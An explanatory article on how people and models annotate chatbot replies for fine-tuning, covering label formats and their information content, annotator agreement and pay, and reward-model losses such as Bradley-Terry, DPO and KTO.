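# Labels and Written Critique: How People and Models Annotate Chatbot Replies for Fine-Tuning

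## What annotating a chatbot's replies means

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next word or word fragment (a token), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that can continue almost any document but does not reliably do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following instructions helpfully and safely. Developers close much of the gap in a second stage, in which someone judges the model's replies and the developers train the model further on those judgements.

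An annotation is a judgement attached to a model's reply so that developers can train on it. The annotator, who makes the judgement, may be a person or another language model. Annotations come in four main forms. A binary label gives a single reply one of two values, such as good or bad. A pairwise preference records which of two replies to the same prompt is better, and sometimes how much better. A multi-part annotation consists of several categorical judgements on one reply, such as scores for correctness and clarity or labels on marked passages. A written critique is free text about what is right or wrong with a reply and often how to improve it.

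### From a reply to a changed model

Prompts are the texts that users type. Developers gather thousands of them, from real use where possible, and have the model reply to each one. The model picks each token at random, in proportion to its probabilities, so the same prompt gives a somewhat different reply every time. Developers call each reply a sample and often draw several per prompt. An annotator reads and judges the samples, and the prompt, reply and annotation together go into the training data. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert advises collecting annotations on replies from the model being trained or a closely related one. Models write differently, so a judgement about one model's writing is a weaker guide to changing another's.

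Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data or rewards. It changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers from which the model computes its probabilities. The most direct way to use annotations is supervised fine-tuning on the replies themselves. Developers keep the replies that annotators judged good, or have people write better ones, and adjust the parameters to make each token of those texts more probable. A related method, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one.

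The longer way puts a reward model between the annotators and the chatbot. A reward model is a second model that developers train on annotations to score replies. It is commonly a language model with a final layer that outputs one number instead of token probabilities. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes several uses for it, such as ranking candidate training data or scoring several chatbot replies so that the user sees only the best-scoring one.

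The best-known use is reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with new replies, faster than any team of annotators could score them. When the annotations used to train the reward model come from people, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

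Ouyang and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used both routes one after the other, and their recipe became the standard one. They hired 40 contractors. They first fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on example replies written by people for about 13,000 prompts. For another stage, the contractors ranked several of the model's replies to each of 33,000 prompts from best to worst, and the team trained a reward model to predict these rankings. The last stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, with the reward model alone scoring the chatbot's replies.

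Contractors then compared replies from the new models, which OpenAI called InstructGPT, with replies from the original GPT-3. They preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, and when the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Most of these contractors had also supplied the training data, which could have biased the results in InstructGPT's favor, but contractors who had supplied none preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

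Pairwise preferences had become the usual format over the five years before that. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without a hand-written reward. Contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds. About an hour of this work was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found comparisons easier in some domains, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning. Other teams applied the method to language in 2019 and 2020, mainly to train models to write summaries, and InstructGPT extended it to instructions of every kind in 2022. That same year, researchers began to propose written critique as a richer signal, arguing that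 a choice between two replies doesn't include the reason for it.

### One reply, five annotations

Suppose a user writes: "I've just burnt my hand on a pan. What should I do?" The model replies: "Hold the burn under cool running water for 20 minutes. Take off any rings before the hand swells. Then put ice on the burn to stop the pain. Cover it loosely with cling film, and see a doctor if it blisters." The third sentence is wrong, because ice can injure burnt skin further. The other three are sound first aid.

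An annotator who works with binary labels marks the reply "bad". Anyone who later sees only the label knows that the reply fell short, but not whether it was rude, too long, or dangerous. The annotator also has to choose a cutoff between "good" and "bad", and a second annotator, impressed by the three good sentences, could reasonably have marked the same reply "good". Either label applies to the whole reply, so training on "bad" makes the advice about running water less probable along with the advice about ice.

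A pairwise preference needs a second reply. If the model, on another try, gives the same advice with paracetamol in place of ice, the annotator might choose this second reply and rate it "second much better", the far end of a six-step scale that starts at "first much better". The rating gives some indication of how serious the difference is, and there is a strong hint of the reason because the two replies differ in a single sentence. Two samples usually differ in length, tone, order and content all at once, however, and then the choice alone does not show which difference decided it. Nor does it show whether the chosen reply is good. Lambert notes that the chosen reply need only be better than the alternative shown, and every reply to a prompt may be wrong.

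An annotator who scores the reply from 1 to 5 on five qualities might give it 2 for correctness, 2 for safety, 4 for completeness, 5 for clarity and 5 for concision. From these scores, a developer can see which qualities are poor, how poor they are, and that the style needs no repair, but not which sentence caused the trouble. If the annotator instead highlights the words "put ice on the burn" and tags them as a factual error, a training method that can use the highlight will avoid penalizing the other three sentences. The highlight and tag still don't explain why the advice is wrong or what the reply should have said instead.

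A three-sentence critique might read, "The advice to cool the burn under running water, take off rings and cover the burn is right, and the reply is short enough to follow in a hurry. But ice should never go on a burn because it can further damage the injured skin, and someone who trusts the rest of the reply will probably use it. The reply should replace that sentence with advice to take paracetamol or ibuprofen for the pain, and say that water alone is enough to cool the burnt hand."

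A reader learns from this critique whether the reply is bad, in what respect, where, why, and what would be better. The critique is least clear about how bad the reply is. "Never" and "damage" suggest a serious fault, but two readers could turn the same three sentences into different grades, which cannot happen with a score.

### How much each format can carry

Information theory provides a way to compare these very different formats by how many bits of information they carry. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An annotation with *n* possible values carries at most log₂ *n* bits, and only if all the values are equally likely and the annotator makes no mistakes does it carry that much.

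| Format | Possible annotations of the burn reply | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Binary label | 2 | 1 |
| Pairwise preference in six steps | 6 | 2.6 |
| One marked passage, without a tag | 861 (every run of consecutive words in a reply of 41 words) | 9.7 |
| Five scores of five levels | 3,125 | 11.6 |
| Critique of about 440 characters | no fixed number | some hundreds, as text |

Real annotations carry less information than these figures, partly because some values are more common than others. If 90% of a chatbot's replies earn the label "good", most labels are predictable, and the average label carries −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits. Scores can also be predicted from one another. An annotator who gives the burn reply 2 for safety is unlikely to give it 5 for correctness, so five scores together hold less than 11.6 bits.

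Labeling errors remove more information than their frequency suggests. A balanced binary label that is wrong a quarter of the time conveys only 0.19 bits, so five such labels on five different replies convey less than one error-free label. Christiano and colleagues built into their reward model the milder assumption that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice is. Half of the random answers are right by chance, which leaves an error rate of 5% and a ceiling of 0.71 bits per balanced comparison.

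English prose carries very roughly one bit of information per character, after discounting what a practised reader could guess from the preceding words. The critique of the burn reply therefore holds a few hundred bits, but most of them determine its wording. Two annotators who agree completely about the ice will still write different sentences, and the difference counts as information by this measure even though it has nothing to do with the quality of the reply. Shortening the critique to "No ice, it damages burnt skin; suggest paracetamol" would lose little that matters for fixing the reply. That version is about 50 characters, so perhaps 50 bits, which is still several times the maximum for the five scores.

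What an annotation format can record is a separate question from what a developer needs from it. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, reports a measurement relevant to both. It used HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which several people compared each pair of replies, scored the comparison and explained their judgment in writing. The survey tested how well a simple classifier could predict which reply the majority preferred. One annotator's choice alone supplied most of the information for this prediction, and the scores and written explanations added only a little.

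The comments carried 0.89 bits of information about how strong a preference was, beyond its direction. That figure dropped to about zero when the comments were shuffled among annotators.

The first of these results was nearly guaranteed, since the majority preference is a tally of the same choices used to predict it. The test also understates how useful the text is, because a small general-purpose encoder first compressed each explanation into 384 numbers. Still, the contrast between the two targets indicates that someone who only wants to know which of two replies people prefer gains little from paying for written explanations.

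### What training keeps

An annotation changes a model only through a training method, which may discard most of the annotation. In early work on RLHF, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, collected preferences on an eight-step scale, which can hold 3 bits. Lambert reports that they kept only the direction of the preference for the reward model, which is at most 1 bit.

Critiques can lose far more information. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, arrange training methods along a "compression spectrum". At one end, the full critique stays in the training data next to the corrected reply. At the other, a comparison of two replies is reduced to a single number. If a developer collects the critique of the burn reply and converts it into a grade of 2 out of 5, at most 2.3 bits go into training. The critique's points about the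 ice, the injured skin and the paracetamol are lost, so the annotator might as well have given the grade directly.

Reinforcement learning provides little information per reply, even before anyone discards any of it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* argues that in supervised fine-tuning every token of the training text provides information, so the total grows with the length of the text. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, a reply of several thousand tokens gets one score, so the information per reply stays about the same however long the reply is. One of the company's training runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each and a reward for a correct answer. At one bit per attempt, that makes 320,000 bits for the entire run.

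The company tested the argument with LoRA, a technique that freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. If reinforcement learning takes in so little information, a very small set should be enough. On a model with 8 billion parameters, training about 3 million additional ones worked as well as training all 8 billion.

A similar calculation for InstructGPT gives an equally small total. Ouyang and colleagues' diagram of their method shows four replies being ranked. Four replies can be ordered in 24 ways, so each ranking carries at most 4.6 bits. Over 33,000 prompts, that makes about 150,000 bits, or 19 kilobytes. The reward model could score any number of new replies, but everything it learned about the contractors' preferences came from those rankings. Together with the example replies, the rankings were enough to make people prefer a small model to one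 a hundred times its size.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, tries to explain how reinforcement learning can achieve so much with so little information. It argues that a reward carries few bits but all of them concern success at the task, while most of the bits in a text concern something else, such as which of two equally good words comes next. Its best evidence is that reinforcement learning works better than fine-tuning a model on the text of its own successful attempts, even though that text provides vastly more bits per attempt than a reward does.

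The essay also notes that a few well-targeted bits are enough only when pretraining has already brought the model close to the wanted behaviour. Rewards of this kind could not teach a model English from nothing. The argument is about rewards and ordinary text, and it only partly applies to critiques, which are much better targeted than web pages. It is still a good reason to treat the figures in the table as upper limits and not as a ranking of usefulness.

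The same bit can also be much more useful to one model than to another. *Seq@K* (2026) compared five independent attempts at a task with five attempts in a row, where the model got feedback after each failure but was not trained on it. On two coding benchmarks, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 only that its code had failed raised its success rate by 17 to 26 percentage points, because it could work out the reason for itself. The same feedback changed the success rates of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points.

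Another benchmark, DKR, grades answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that a reply should meet. Binary feedback raised six models' scores on it by an average of one point. Written critiques helped the models meet many more of the criteria if the critic had seen the rubric. Otherwise, the models corrected about as many missed criteria as they did by simply starting again.

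## How people do the labelling and how far they agree

### Project Lily

OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read users' conversations with ChatGPT and judge its replies. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) described the work in September 2026, drawing on leaked instruction guides, Slack channels and real prompts. Anthropic told Cox's outlet, 404 Media, that it also uses human reviewers.

A contractor chooses a task from a dashboard and sees a real user's prompt, sometimes with the rest of the conversation. The username is missing, but a summary of the user's past requests sometimes appears above the prompt and may mention where the user lives. OpenAI first runs the text through a model that removes personal information, but admits that the model misses some. Contractors have to escalate any task that still contains personal details or raises a safety concern.

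Otherwise the contractor reads the prompt, summarizes what the user seems to be asking for, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's replies. The summary probably helps with consistency. If a user pastes in a cover letter and types "thoughts?", one contractor may take this as a request for proofreading and another as a request for a frank opinion on the writer's chances. They will then rate the same replies differently, even if they agree on what good writing is. A supervisor who has both summaries can see that they interpreted the request differently.

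According to one guide, an excellent reply should "understand the user's intent, provide helpful and accurate assistance" and be clear, natural and "appropriately warm". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which draws on Cox's reporting, lists narrower criteria. Contractors look for emojis, condescension, sycophancy and "AI-speak", and for replies in which ChatGPT claims to have a human life, such as "as a chef, I like to...". They flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy. People are much more likely to disagree about how much warmth is appropriate than about whether a reply contains an emoji. Clashing rules also make even careful contractors disagree. One reviewer called the work "very rote" and complained that the rules kept changing and often clashed.

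Tasks at other companies are similar. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes the Guardian's account of a contractor who works on Google's Gemini. She gets a prompt with two replies, chooses the one that follows the guidelines better and rates it for violations. *I Work in Hollywood* (Fowler, 2026) is by a screenwriter who took 20 AI training contracts in eight months. One job was to grade replies from 1 to 5 and justify each grade in writing. The project manager wanted the justifications copied word for word from the scoring guidelines.

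### Recruitment and pay

Most annotators work for intermediary companies rather than directly for AI developers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among these companies. The Verge and New York Magazine followed one of Mercor's recruits, a former journalist they call Katya. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* excerpts their report in English, and 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) gives a fuller account in Chinese.

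An AI called Melvin interviewed Katya over her webcam and asked specific questions about her résumé. Some weeks later, Mercor emailed her an offer that required her to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people who were writing sample prompts, an ideal reply to each, and a detailed list of what made that reply ideal. Nobody told her whose model the work was for. The project stopped two days after she started. Her next job was to rate conversations with a chatbot for tone and for how well it followed instructions, and the onboarding call was scheduled for 45 minutes after she signed.

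Earlier chatbots relied on cheaper and less specialized labor. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes the outsourced workers who helped make ChatGPT less toxic. Nieman Lab reported that by 2024 a freelance journalist in California was earning $17 to $20 an hour on most projects at Outlier, where she rated anonymized chats against a rubric in half-hour blocks.

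According to 凤凰网, chatbots trained on such ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much professional work. Programming was an exception because a computer can check whether code runs. Nobody has a test like that for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers began paying people in each profession to write down what good work looks like.

Mercor now claims that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) put the company's valuation at $10 billion. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report from October, lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a condensed matter physicist and up to $120 for a software engineer. Experts make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

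Most of the work pays much less than the attorney's rate. On December 5, 2026, the median advertised rate across 49 platforms was $50 an hour, with a typical range of $35 to $150, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*. Rates vary widely by platform. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the site's *The AI Training Rate Card* shows a median of $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners.

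An advertised rate also leaves out unpaid time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that Outlier workers in five countries said their training and meetings were mostly unpaid. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by a union and an advocacy group, found a median wage of $15 an hour and a median week of 29 paid hours. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% received any pay for the wait. A worker with the median wage and paid hours who also waited eight hours a week without pay would earn less than $12 an hour.

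The survey covered many kinds of data work and had only 160 respondents, but two of its findings bear on annotation quality. About 87% of respondents regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Of those who worked to an estimated time per task, more than half felt that it was often too short for accurate work. Buyers are therefore responsible for some of what looks like carelessness in annotation data.

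### Agreement beyond chance

Developers seldom have a correct answer to check a judgement of a reply against, so they compare annotators' judgements with each other. Suppose two people label the same 100 replies "good" or "bad". They agree that 70 are good and 10 are bad, and they disagree on the other 20, with each person labelling ten of those "good".

| | Second annotator: good | Second annotator: bad | Total |
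|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: good | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First annotator: bad | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Their raw agreement is 80%, which sounds high. But each of them says "good" 80% of the time, and two people who handed out labels at that rate without reading anything would often match by luck. Both would say "good" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of replies and "bad" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for a total of 68%. Cohen's kappa is the improvement on this chance rate, as a share of the largest improvement possible:

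κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The correction for chance matters most when one label is much more common than the other. If one annotator clicks "good" on 100 replies without reading them, and another reads them all and finds 80 good, their raw agreement is 80% but kappa is 0. If good and bad replies were equally common, the same 80% would give a kappa of 0.6. For scores, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts large gaps more than small ones. With the usual quadratic weights, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one.

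The best-known agreement figures date from 2022. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and that contractors who had supplied no training data agreed on 77%. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers behind the company's early helpfulness data only about 63% of the time. Chance agreement on a pairwise preference is about 50%, because the better reply is equally likely to come first or second, so these rates correspond to kappas of very roughly 0.45, 0.55 and 0.26.

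OpenAI had also chosen its contractors partly by testing how well their rankings matched the researchers' own. People selected this way should agree with one another more than people in general would, and their preferences will lean towards those of the researchers.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students annotate 720 items from the Anthropic data, with two students per item. When the students chose between two replies, with "no preference" as a third option, they gave the same answer 59% of the time (kappa 0.40). They also scored each reply separately from 1 to 5, and the preferences implied by the two students' scores matched 54% of the time (kappa 0.38). The two students contradicted each other outright, one preferring the first reply and the other the second, on 19% of items in the comparisons and 14%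 in the scores.

The students rated "quality" under deliberately vague instructions that didn't define it, so a commercial project with a detailed guide might get higher agreement. The small gap between the formats is the more useful result. Developers often justify pairwise preferences by saying that people compare more reliably than they score, but this experiment found no evidence of that.

### More annotators, fewer contested items

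A developer can get more accurate labels by paying several people to judge each item and taking the majority label. If each annotator independently gets a quarter of binary labels wrong, the majority of three is wrong 16% of the time and the majority of five 10%. At $50 an hour and 12 minutes per item, one judgement costs $10, three cost $30 and five cost $50, excluding review.

Spending the same money on labels for new replies is often better. If a quarter of labels are wrong, three balanced labels carry 3 × 0.19 = 0.57 bits of information when they are on three different replies, but only 0.37 bits when they are on a single reply and reduced to a majority verdict. The main reason to label a reply more than once is that nobody can otherwise measure agreement or find out which annotators are guessing.

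Many projects remove the disagreement they find among annotators. Three to five people annotate each item, and the developer keeps the three judgements that are closest together. If even those are far apart, the developer discards the item. Filtering of this kind raised agreement in Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset of comparisons, from a weighted kappa of 0.489 to 0.878.

Part of any such rise in kappa comes from the filtering itself. If five annotators assign binary labels by flipping coins, at least three labels will always match. Keeping the closest three therefore produces a kappa of 1 across the dataset, even though nobody read the replies. Finer scales reduce this effect but don't remove it. The unfiltered kappa is the better measure of how far the annotators agree, and a high kappa after filtering is weak evidence that the labels are right.

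Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped every item where two students' scores were three or more points apart. This removed roughly a tenth of the items and raised weighted kappa from 0.48 to 0.70 for single scores and from 0.43 to 0.72 for comparisons. They concluded that the remaining data was of high quality.

The researchers' other results suggest that discarding items on which annotators disagree is a crude filter. The same students judged the same texts in both formats, so items that were ambiguous in themselves should have caused disagreement in both. Only about a quarter of the discarded items did. When they pooled both formats, which gave four judgements per item, agreement on the contested comparisons was still no better than chance. So the filter mostly removes items where the disagreement depended on who happened to answer and how the question was asked, and extra judgements do not reliably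 make those items usable.

Some projects have reviewers check each piece of work instead of having several people label the same item. beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* reports that 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers have written tasks based on real occupations for OpenAI's Project Stagecraft, earning at least $50 an hour. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026) adds that each submission is reviewed twice at the contracting company, Handshake AI, and a third time at OpenAI. Review is more useful for long written work, where an experienced reader can say what is wrong, than for a preference given without reasons, which a reviewer can only agree or disagree with.

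### Carelessness or conviction

Inattention and differences of opinion can produce the same agreement rate. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model of an annotator who judges some items carefully and decides the others by a coin flip. If all annotators have the same opinions but each flips a coin on 32% of comparisons, any two of them will match 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's contractors did. Two annotators who always pay attention will also match 73% of the time if they come from a population that splits 84 to 16 on every comparison.

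If annotators disagree only by chance, their disagreement is noise, and the developer should remove it. Liu and colleagues cite studies that found noise in more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets, and others in which flipped labels made the trained model markedly worse. But if annotators disagree because they hold different views, always taking the majority label leaves no record of the views of one person in six.

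Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give an example of a disagreement that more careful labelling would not settle. A user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A good reply should be accurate, refer the user to an expert where necessary and avoid causing needless anxiety. These principles conflict, so the best reply depends on which one an annotator puts first. It may be a gentle reply that plays down the symptoms or a blunt one that lists serious illnesses and sends the user to a doctor.

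The same researchers also measured how annotators used this latitude in two public datasets on safety, and found that they often used it arbitrarily. So those who treat disagreement as noise and those who treat it as information are probably each right about part of the data. The subject matter can help distinguish the two. An annotator who approves of putting ice on a burn has made a mistake, but one who finds a reply too blunt may want something different from a chatbot.

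To keep real differences between annotators, a developer has to store each person's judgement separately instead of merging them into one label. Some researchers then train reward models to distinguish groups of users with different preferences. Dsouza and Kovatchev report that this outperformed existing approaches by 10 to 25%. Written critiques also help, because an annotator who writes "this will frighten the user" shows which principle they put first.

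A direct test is to show people the same comparison twice. The coin flippers would contradict themselves on 27% of the repeats, while careful annotators with settled opinions never would. Liu and colleagues propose such self-consistency checks as an alternative to the usual comparison with an expert, with whom a careful annotator may legitimately disagree.

Suppose careful annotators match the expert 75% of the time, and one annotator flips a coin on 30% of items. This annotator would match the expert 67.5% of the time. Over 100 checked items, luck typically shifts such a rate by about four points, so a shortfall of 7.5 points is hard to distinguish from bad luck or unusual taste. The gap is larger on 100 repeated items, where the same annotator would give the same label both times on about 75% of them, compared with 100% for a careful annotator.

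People are less consistent than this assumes. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment expressed the same preference only 60% of the time when they scored two replies separately and when they chose between them. Their self-agreement (kappa) was 0.50, not far above the 0.38 to 0.40 between different students. These are different tasks, so repeating the same one would probably show higher agreement. Still, a company that docked pay for every inconsistency would penalize some honest changes of mind.

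Liu and colleagues also worked out how pay should depend on such checks, comparing a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with a sliding scale, where pay rises steadily with measured quality. Both leave the company worse off than if it could observe effort directly. As the number of checked items, *n*, grows, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) for the bonus and 1/*n* for the sliding scale. Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore cuts the loss by a factor of about 2.3 with the bonus and 4 with the sliding scale, and no other contract improves faster than the sliding scale. These results are theorems about annotators who weigh effort against money, and they don't cover annotators with other motives.

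### AI use and sabotage

Some annotators have other motives, and some save effort by using AI, which a coin-flip model leaves out. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. All three had been told not to use AI for the work, and two knew of people who had lost their jobs for it. One contractor called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

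The contractors who review other contractors' work are supposed to look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. They may not use detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable, and they may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. The instructions also include the line "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI", so that people don't learn what to hide.

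A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to Cox that they either chose replies at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating replies. That is probably right if several people annotate each item, but if only one person does, every sabotaged label goes into training.

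Comparing annotators with their colleagues exposes a saboteur, who always picks the worse reply, sooner than someone who clicks at random. Where careful annotators match each other 73% of the time, the saboteur will match them about 27% of the time and the random clicker about 50%. Repeating items exposes the random clicker sooner, because the saboteur picks the same reply both times. Neither check works well against an annotator who pastes in a model's verdict. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that models agreed with each other more than people did, so a team that secretly relied on models might have a higher kappa than one that did its own labelling.

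Written critiques should make low effort easier to detect. A single label contains nothing to inspect, and a random one is right half the time, so a supervisor has to check dozens to identify careless work. One critique can be enough if it praises something the reply does not contain, or if it would fit any reply. The effect of shuffling the HelpSteer3 comments suggests that annotators who make an effort write comments specific to their own judgement.

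That advantage was larger before chatbots could write a specific and fluent critique in seconds. A supervisor now has to read each critique to judge both whether a person wrote it and whether it is sound, while a computer can check labels for agreement with almost no human effort. I know of no experiment that directly compares the two formats on this point, and the dismissals that Cox describes don't settle it because they show only whom the reviewers caught. Project guidelines can also remove the advantage. When a manager wants justifications copied verbatim from the scoring guidelines, as Fowler's did, careful and careless annotators will submit the same words.

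## Good-or-bad labels and choices between two replies

### From a choice to a score

A choice between two replies has no number in it, but a reward model has to output one. Developers usually bridge the gap with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. It assumes that every reply has a score *r*, and that the probability of an annotator preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

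P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the reward model's scores fit the annotator's choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose a reward model gives the burn reply with ice a score of 1.2 and the version with paracetamol 0.7, but the annotator chose paracetamol. The difference is −0.5, so the scores imply a probability of 38% for the annotator's choice, and the loss is 0.97. The gradient for each score has size 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, so a training step of size 0.5 raises the paracetamol reply's score by 0.31 and lowers the ice reply's by 0.31. The paracetamol reply now leads by 0.12, and the loss falls to 0.63. If the paracetamol reply had already led by 3, the same step size would have moved each score by only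 0.02. In real training, the step changes the model's parameters, so the scores of similar replies change too.

Adding 10 to both scores would leave the loss unchanged. The scores have no natural zero and mean something only relative to one another.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, uses the same loss without a separate reward model. In place of each score it puts the change in the chatbot's own probability of writing that reply:

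loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

Here π is the probability that the chatbot in training gives to the whole reply, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage, and β is a constant such as 0.1. If training has doubled the probability of the chosen reply and halved that of the rejected one, the difference is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14 and the loss is still 0.63, so training will push the two probabilities much further apart. The loss also falls when both replies become less probable, as long as the rejected reply's probability falls by a larger factor.

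DPO doesn't require training a reward model or generating new replies, but it does not always produce the best chatbot. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier tests at Nvidia in which a form of reinforcement learning did substantially better than DPO with similar data.

### Using the strength of a preference

The plain Bradley-Terry loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. One variant subtracts a margin *m*, larger for stronger preferences, from the difference in scores:

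loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

Another multiplies the plain loss by the strength *s*:

loss = −s log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If an annotator marked a pair "much better", with *m* and *s* both set to 3, and the chosen reply already scores 3 points higher than the other, the plain loss is 0.05, so the pair has little further effect on training. With the margin, the loss is 0.69, the same as the plain loss for two equal scores, and training keeps widening the gap. The scaled loss is 0.15, the same as the total plain loss for three copies of the pair. Wang and colleagues used the scaled version because Nvidia had found it better than the other two.

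Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, turn strength into a probability instead. They would have the guidelines define "slightly better" as "75% of people would prefer this reply". With *z* for that share and *d* for the first reply's lead in score, the loss becomes:

loss = −z log σ(d) − (1 − z) log σ(−d)

For *z* = 0.75, this loss is lowest at *d* = log 3, about 1.1, and rises if the gap widens further. A tie has a *z* of 0.5 and pulls the two scores together. Developers who use the plain loss have to discard ties, and some discard much more. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 team collected preferences at four strengths, merged the top two and discarded the rest.

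The same researchers trained small reward models on labels with different numbers of levels and tested them on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons. A 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 76.7% with two-way labels to 80.2% with a tie option and 81.0% with five levels. A 2-billion-parameter model improved from 82.4% to 85.8% with the tie option but gained nothing more from five levels.

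The researchers simulated these labels by drawing them at random from probabilities that a larger reward model computed for each pair, so many of the two-way labels were wrong by design. Their simulated annotators also all meant the same thing by "slightly". In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators at one contracting firm mostly gave firm verdicts, while those at another, who worked on different languages, hedged more. Wang and colleagues suspect that the firms' training explains part of this difference, though easier prompts could too. The simulated gains therefore show what strength labels offer if all annotators use the scale as intended.

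### Training on single labels

A comparison requires two replies to the same prompt and someone to read both. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), introduced in *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), requires only replies labelled good or bad and a frozen copy of the chatbot. The good and bad replies can belong to different prompts, and one kind can be much more common than the other.

The name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point. KTO starts from the same quantity as DPO, *r* = log(π/π₀), which measures how much more probable a reply has become. The reference point *z₀* measures how far the chatbot has drifted from its frozen copy in general. The losses are:

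good reply: λ_D [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

bad reply: λ_U [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

The loss falls when a good reply becomes more probable or a bad reply becomes less probable. Indiscriminate changes to the chatbot reduce the loss little, because they also raise *z₀*. The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for an imbalance between good and bad replies. If there is one good reply for every ten bad ones, the researchers advise weighting each good reply 10 to 15 times as heavily as each bad one.

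Suppose the burn reply has the label "bad", β is 0.1 and λ_U is 1. Before training, *r* and *z₀* are both 0 and the loss is 0.5. If *z₀* stays at 0, the loss falls to 0.12 when *r* reaches −20. The whole reply is then about 500 million times less probable than before training, but if it has 50 tokens, each token is only about a third less probable on average.

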